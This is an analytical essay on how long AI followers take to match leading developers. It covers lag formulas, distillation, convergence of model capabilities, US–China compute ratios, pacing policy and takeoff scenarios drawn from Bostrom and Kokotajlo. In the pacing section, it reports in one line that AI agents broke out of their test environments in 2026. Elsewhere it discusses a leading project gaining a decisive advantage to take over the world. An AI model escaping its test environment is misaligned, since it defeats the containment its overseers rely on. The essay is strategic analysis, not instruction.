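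(a × b)^T = R, or T = ln R / (ln a + ln b).

T is a forward-looking lag, the time from the date of the leader's model until a follower matches it. The table gives T in months for a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Catch-up progress per year (a) | Follower's compute stays flat (b = 1) | Follower's compute grows fivefold a year (b = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 | 10 |
| 6× | 15 | 8 |
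| 10× | 12 | 7 |
| 20× | 9 | 6 |
| 60× | 7 | 5 |

The growth factor b includes cheaper hardware as well as bigger budgets. Under Epoch AI's estimate of hardware progress, a follower that never raises its spending still has b = 1.49, which cuts the lag at tenfold catch-up progress from 12 months to about 10. The Meek Models paper by Gundlach and colleagues uses fivefold growth, the rate for the largest training runs from 2010 to 2022. A follower short of chips may not be able to grow that fast.

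Catch-up progress matters most when the follower's compute is flat. In that case, raising a from 3 to 20 shortens the lead by 16 months, compared with only about four months if the follower's compute grows fivefold a year. The lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so doubling the leader's compute advantage adds only about two months when a = 10 and b = 5.

The lag stays constant only if the compute ratio does. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's threefold, the lag lengthens by 1.8 months a year at tenfold catch-up progress. The formula also applies the same a to small and large runs, so it underestimates a small follower's lag if the newest methods mainly help large runs.

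### Counting distillation only once

Distillation can give the follower a one-off saving, which has the same effect in the formula as a smaller compute ratio. It also makes later models look more efficient, which raises some estimates of a. In an early case, DistilBERT needed 3% of the compute used for BERT, according to Epoch AI. Fitting a trend to those two models would treat the whole drop as yearly progress.

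Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and its compute grows fivefold in a year. Over the same year, compute requirements fall tenfold, with distillation accounting for a factor of 3. If a includes the whole saving, it is 10 and the lag is 7.1 months. If distillation is treated as a one-off saving instead, a and the compute ratio both fall to about 3.3, and the lag is 5.1 months. Reducing the ratio while keeping a at 10 gives 3.7 months, but this counts the saving from distillation twice.

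The separate treatment is better for a follower that can query the leader's model as soon as it comes out. But it needs an estimate of a that excludes distilled models, and most available estimates include them.

### What the observed lag implies about compute

The formula also works backwards. A lag of T years implies a compute ratio of (a × b)^T. If a × b = 100, for instance with twentyfold catch-up progress and fivefold compute growth, a four-month lag implies

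100^(4/12) ≈ 4.6.

With tenfold catch-up progress, a × b is 50 and the implied ratio is 3.7. The choice of lag matters more. A six-month lag, Epoch AI's 2026 average for open-weight models under its stricter rule, implies a ratio of 7.1. A seven-month lag, the average for Chinese models from 2023 to 2025, implies 9.8.

Published estimates of the compute gap cover about the same range. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts 77% of compute capacity in the United States and 12% in China, a ratio of 6.4. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), gives a ratio of roughly seven and a lead of six to nine months. With a = 10 and b = 5, the formula predicts a lead of six months for that ratio. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a study for the research organisation Forethought, puts the national ratio at nine, but the ratio between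 one leading American company and a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5. For these ratios, the formula predicts leads of 6.7 and 3.8 months.

This is encouraging, but it is a weak test. With threefold catch-up progress, a ratio of 3.5 gives a lag of 5.5 months, which would also look reasonable, so the observed lags aren't enough to determine a.

National totals are also the wrong input, strictly speaking, because the formula compares training runs. A follower that spends a larger share of its compute on final runs has a smaller disadvantage there. If the leader has ten times the research compute but divides it as OpenAI did, while the follower divides its own as MiniMax did, the ratio between final runs is

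10 × 9.6/22.6 ≈ 4.2.

That is close to the 4.6 above. The follower pays for this by running fewer experiments, which should slow its later progress.

### The shortest possible delay

If both developers have equal compute, R is 1 and the formula gives a lag of zero. That is plausible for gradual improvements that both can predict. Training time doesn't add to the lag in this case, because the follower can start its training run before the leader releases anything.

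If the follower must see the leader's model first, it also has to notice what is new, reproduce the method and train. If noticing and reproducing take a month in total and the training run takes three, the figure Epoch AI uses as an example, the lag is at least four months, however much compute the follower has. A follower that needs seven months to afford the run can do the copying while it waits, so the lag is the longer of the two times, not their sum.

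A four-month lag could therefore reflect this minimum delay, in which case it is weak evidence about compute. The original DeepSeek-R1 appeared 4.3 months after o1-preview, which is consistent with such a minimum. But Moonshot matched Claude Fable 5.1 in 64 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro, by further training a model it already had. The minimum seems to apply to new methods and new base models, and much less to steady improvement of existing models.

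### A lag in months and a gap in ability

When progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months becomes a larger lead in capability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every seven months, a leader that is four months ahead can complete tasks 2^(4/7), or about 1.5, times as long as its follower can. At the doubling time of about 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026, the same four months means tasks 2.2 times as long. When the leader can do a 24-hour task, the follower can do one of about 16 hours at the slower pace and 11 hours at the faster one.

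In the lag formula, too, if methods improve faster for everyone, the follower's wait is shorter, but the leader still has R times the follower's effective compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that 1% more compute goes with 0.45% longer tasks. At that rate, a leader with ten times a follower's compute could complete tasks 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times as long. The follower would be ten and a half months behind if task length doubled every seven months, and a little over five months behind if it doubled every 3.6 months. The lag is about half as long in the second case, although the gap in ability is the same. The 2.8 is rough, but the ratio between the two lags doesn't depend on it.

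The gap in ability is more useful to a company choosing a model today, but a government preparing for the spread of a dangerous ability needs to know the lag.

### The case for convergence

The Meek Models paper bases its prediction that the gap in ability will itself shrink on a scaling law for training loss:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where C is effective compute in FLOP and 1.7 is the floor. A leader and a "meek" follower both start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. Better algorithms multiply everyone's effective compute by 2.8 a year and better hardware multiplies it by 1.4. The follower's budget never changes, while the leader's grows about 3.6-fold a year. The equations then give the following losses above the floor.

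| Years | Leader's budget | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $114 trillion | 0.01 | Under 0.001 | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after 3.3 years and then closes. The leader's run in the last row would cost about as much as the world produces in a year, so nobody could pay for it. The argument still holds, because a leader that spent less would have an even smaller advantage. Gundlach and colleagues tried letting the leader's investment slow or stop after five years and found little change.

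The time the gap takes to peak depends on the exponent, which is 0.155 in the main version of the model. With an older scaling law's exponent of 0.057, the gap takes nine or ten years to peak. If the model starts in 2019, when training GPT-2 cost about $25,000 to $50,000, then in the main version the leader's advantage over anyone with that budget is greatest in the early to mid-2020s.

The follower's lag grows without limit even as the gap in loss disappears. In the table's tenth year, the follower would need another 9.3 years to reach the loss the leader has already reached, because its effective compute grows about fourfold a year and it is more than 300,000 times behind in spending. Whether the lead lasts depends entirely on whether the small remaining difference in loss matters.

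The paper estimates how much text an ideal judge would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts better. The answer is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss, which gives 13 tokens when the gap is widest, 30 after ten years and 220 after twenty. Gundlach and colleagues take the rising numbers as a sign that the models become indistinguishable. But 220 tokens is less than a page, so an ideal judge would still find the difference quickly, though a human reader would need far more text.

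A small difference in loss can also correspond to a large difference in ability. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that learns arithmetic barely improves its average loss. When the paper models tasks that need two or five correct answers in a row, the leader keeps its advantage longer.

Convergence comes sooner for someone who only wants to run a model. A model ten times larger costs about ten times as much per token to run, but corresponds to 100 times the training compute. If the price of use falls ninefold a year, the rate the paper takes from earlier Epoch AI data, a fixed budget buys access each year to models with 81 times the training compute of the year before. At the newer estimate of about fivefold, the yearly increase is 25 times, still faster than the leader's effective compute grows in the paper's model. This assumes that somebody trains those larger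 models and lets others use them.

The paper's data are mixed. The gap in MMLU-Pro scores between the best models and those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens has shrunk quickly. When models are compared by size instead of price, the gap looks constant or growing, and the widest gap came earlier than the theory predicts. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the paper, calls the data suggestive but sparse.

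A more basic doubt is that the equations describe models that imitate a fixed body of human text, which limits how much they can learn. Reinforcement learning and training on data it generates itself let a model acquire skills that the text doesn't contain. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their result holds for models trained this way. They also exclude direct contests, in which a small advantage can decide who wins. Since leaders now get much of their improvement from reinforcement learning, the paper is better evidence about familiar tasks becoming cheap than about leads in general.

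If the argument is right, a few large developers will have much stronger models than everyone else for a limited period, which the paper calls a "governance window". Careful developers could use this period to design safeguards before similar models become common, but it would also let a small group accumulate power.

### When compute speeds up research

So far the models have treated better methods as something that arrives for everyone. A leader with more compute can also find them faster, especially if it runs AI systems as researchers. Parrack estimates that an American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival might do research 1.9 times as fast, if both have equally capable AI. Speed grows more slowly than compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The two numbers imply that it grows with roughly the square root:

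3.5^0.51 ≈ 1.9.

How a country divides its compute therefore matters. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States can't. Suppose the United States has nine times China's compute, split equally among four companies. Each company then has 2.25 times the compute of a single Chinese project that uses all of China's, and by the same rule works only 1.5 times as fast.

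Parrack argues that America leads by several years in compute but only a few months in research. A follower whose compute doubles each year takes 3.2 years to cover a ninefold gap, and one whose compute triples takes two. A thief can copy research results or a model's weights overnight, but not the data centres. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* also expects the compute lead to last through 2027 and 2028. SMIC, the Chinese chipmaker, gets fewer working chips from its process than Taiwan's TSMC does, and those chips perform worse. It also lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML has managed to build.

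The compute lead would be useful even if research speeds were equal, because it lets the leader run more AI workers. Parrack supposes that China puts half its compute into research. If the United States matched that amount, it would have

(9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 17

times as much compute left for everything else. If three American companies each matched the Chinese research budget separately, the figure would be 15. Most of this advantage depends on keeping the ninefold ratio, so it rests on chip supply and enforcement more than on any lead in algorithms.

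### Research and borrowing together

The measured lags have mostly stayed within a limited range, even though a faster leader should pull steadily away. Copying can explain this, because a follower that is further behind has more to copy, as in Aghion and Jaravel's model of countries.

Let g be the leader's advantage, measured in years of the follower's own unaided research. The leader works at 1.9 times the follower's unaided speed. The follower advances by one year each year on its own, plus k × g through borrowing. The advantage stops changing when

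1.9 = 1 + k × g.

Nobody has measured k. If it is 1.5, the advantage settles at 7.2 months of the follower's own work. The leader makes that much progress in 3.8 months, which is close to the observed four-month lag. The follower then progresses as fast as the leader, but 47% of its progress is borrowed from the leader.

AI that improves AI research could upset this balance. If each year of lead made the leader's research 40% faster, the lead would settle at about 14.6 months instead of 7.2. If the boost exceeded about 79% per year of lead, borrowing could no longer keep up and the lead would grow without limit. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the existing boost from AI as perhaps noticeable but not game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years. The outcome depends on whether the boost to research grows faster than followers' ability to copy, and there are no good estimates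 of either.

### If the leader slows down

After AI agents broke out of their test environments in several incidents in 2026, the heads of leading AI companies called for "pacing", or deliberately developing frontier models below full speed. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the relevant figure is then the gap that would exist if American companies slowed down without an agreement with China, not the current number of months between American and Chinese models. That gap depends on how much of China's progress is home-grown.

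*America First*, an essay from August 2026, draws the most far-reaching conclusion from the idea that followers borrow part of their progress from the leader. It suggests that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models might slow both countries without a treaty. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation and that Chinese companies have pioneered important techniques themselves. It proposes measuring what share of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models.

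In the simple model, if the leader uses twice as much compute for research as the follower, instead of 3.5 times as much, it works about 1.4 times as fast as the follower. The table shows the advantage the leader keeps in the long run, measured in months of the follower's research.

| Leader's research speed | Borrowing as before (k = 1.5) | Borrowing cut by two thirds (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | 7.2 | 21.6 |
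| 1.4× | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| 1.0× | 0 | 0 |

Parrack says that a United States spending twice China's research budget would still extend its lead. In this model, the lead grows only if borrowing also falls by more than half; otherwise the slower leader keeps a smaller lead. Parrack treats security as part of the plan, since pacing gives companies time to protect themselves against espionage and distillation, and says that the lead can't be relied on without that protection. tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot to Chinese capabilities and is relatively easy to fix.

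If the leader only slows to the follower's own pace, the lead shrinks gradually. After a year, 1.6 months of it remain if borrowing continues as before, and 4.4 months remain if borrowing falls by two thirds. If the leader stops completely, the follower catches up in about five months with borrowing as before and about six with reduced borrowing. The difference is small because the follower can close most of the gap without borrowing once the leader has stopped.

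Once the follower catches up, it has nothing left to borrow from the leader and can advance only through its own research, so its speed falls by almost half. A follower that had relied on the leader for nearly everything would almost stop. The large experiment budgets at MiniMax and Z.ai make this unlikely, although some of that spending may have gone toward copying.

Slowing down may also shorten the lead less than these numbers suggest. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, so a steadier pace without such setbacks might be no slower overall. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, rejects the claim that pacing would let China win, arguing that it rests on a misreading of China's capabilities. *America First* points out that companies could slow their public releases more than their internal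 research, which would protect the lead.

### Lead time and takeoff time

The importance of a four-month lead also depends on how much happens in that time. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. He asks whether the leading project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to take over the world.

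If the takeoff lasts one month, a project four months ahead finishes before its nearest rival begins. If it lasts two years, the leader is only a sixth of the way through when the rival starts. Bostrom thought the leader might still win in the longer case. A reader's summary of the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence (2020)*, attributes this to exponential growth once AI does most of the work of improving itself. A four-month lead means twice the rival's ability if ability doubles every four months, and 16 times if it doubles every month.

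In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) defended a similar conclusion by analogy with history. A soft takeoff here means something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought a technological lead of 30 years was plausibly enough for a decisive advantage during and after the Industrial Revolution. At that speed, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough, and companies sometimes have leads of that length.

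In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew part of the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars enter a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Discoveries that everyone can use are like a wind that pushes both cars equally. If most of the acceleration comes from this wind, the distance grows slightly and the time between the cars shrinks.

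Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its follower lacks, and the follower gains 9 public ideas a month, so the lead is 3.3 months. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 90 ideas a month, and the same 30 ideas give a lead of only ten days. If the leader now keeps 10 new ideas a month to itself, it has 150 private ideas after a year, five times as many as before, but its lead is still only 1.7 months.

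So a leader that contributes little to overall progress will struggle to keep a lead of fixed length. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage.

A commenter on the review asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and Kokotajlo allowed that it might. If research becomes ten times faster, a three-year lead may shrink to about four months, but the lead needed for a decisive advantage may also shrink, from 30 years to three. The leader has a tenth of the lead it needs in both cases, so faster progress helps it only if the required lead shrinks by a larger factor than its own.

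Another commenter suggested that leaks through spying and staff moves might not speed up along with research, which would make ideas easier to keep secret. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was unsure whether it would be enough. In the borrowing model, if both developers' research becomes five times faster and k stays at 1.5, the lag remains 3.8 months but covers five times as much progress. If copying also becomes five times faster, for example because AI can reconstruct a method from a few clues, the lag falls to about three weeks.
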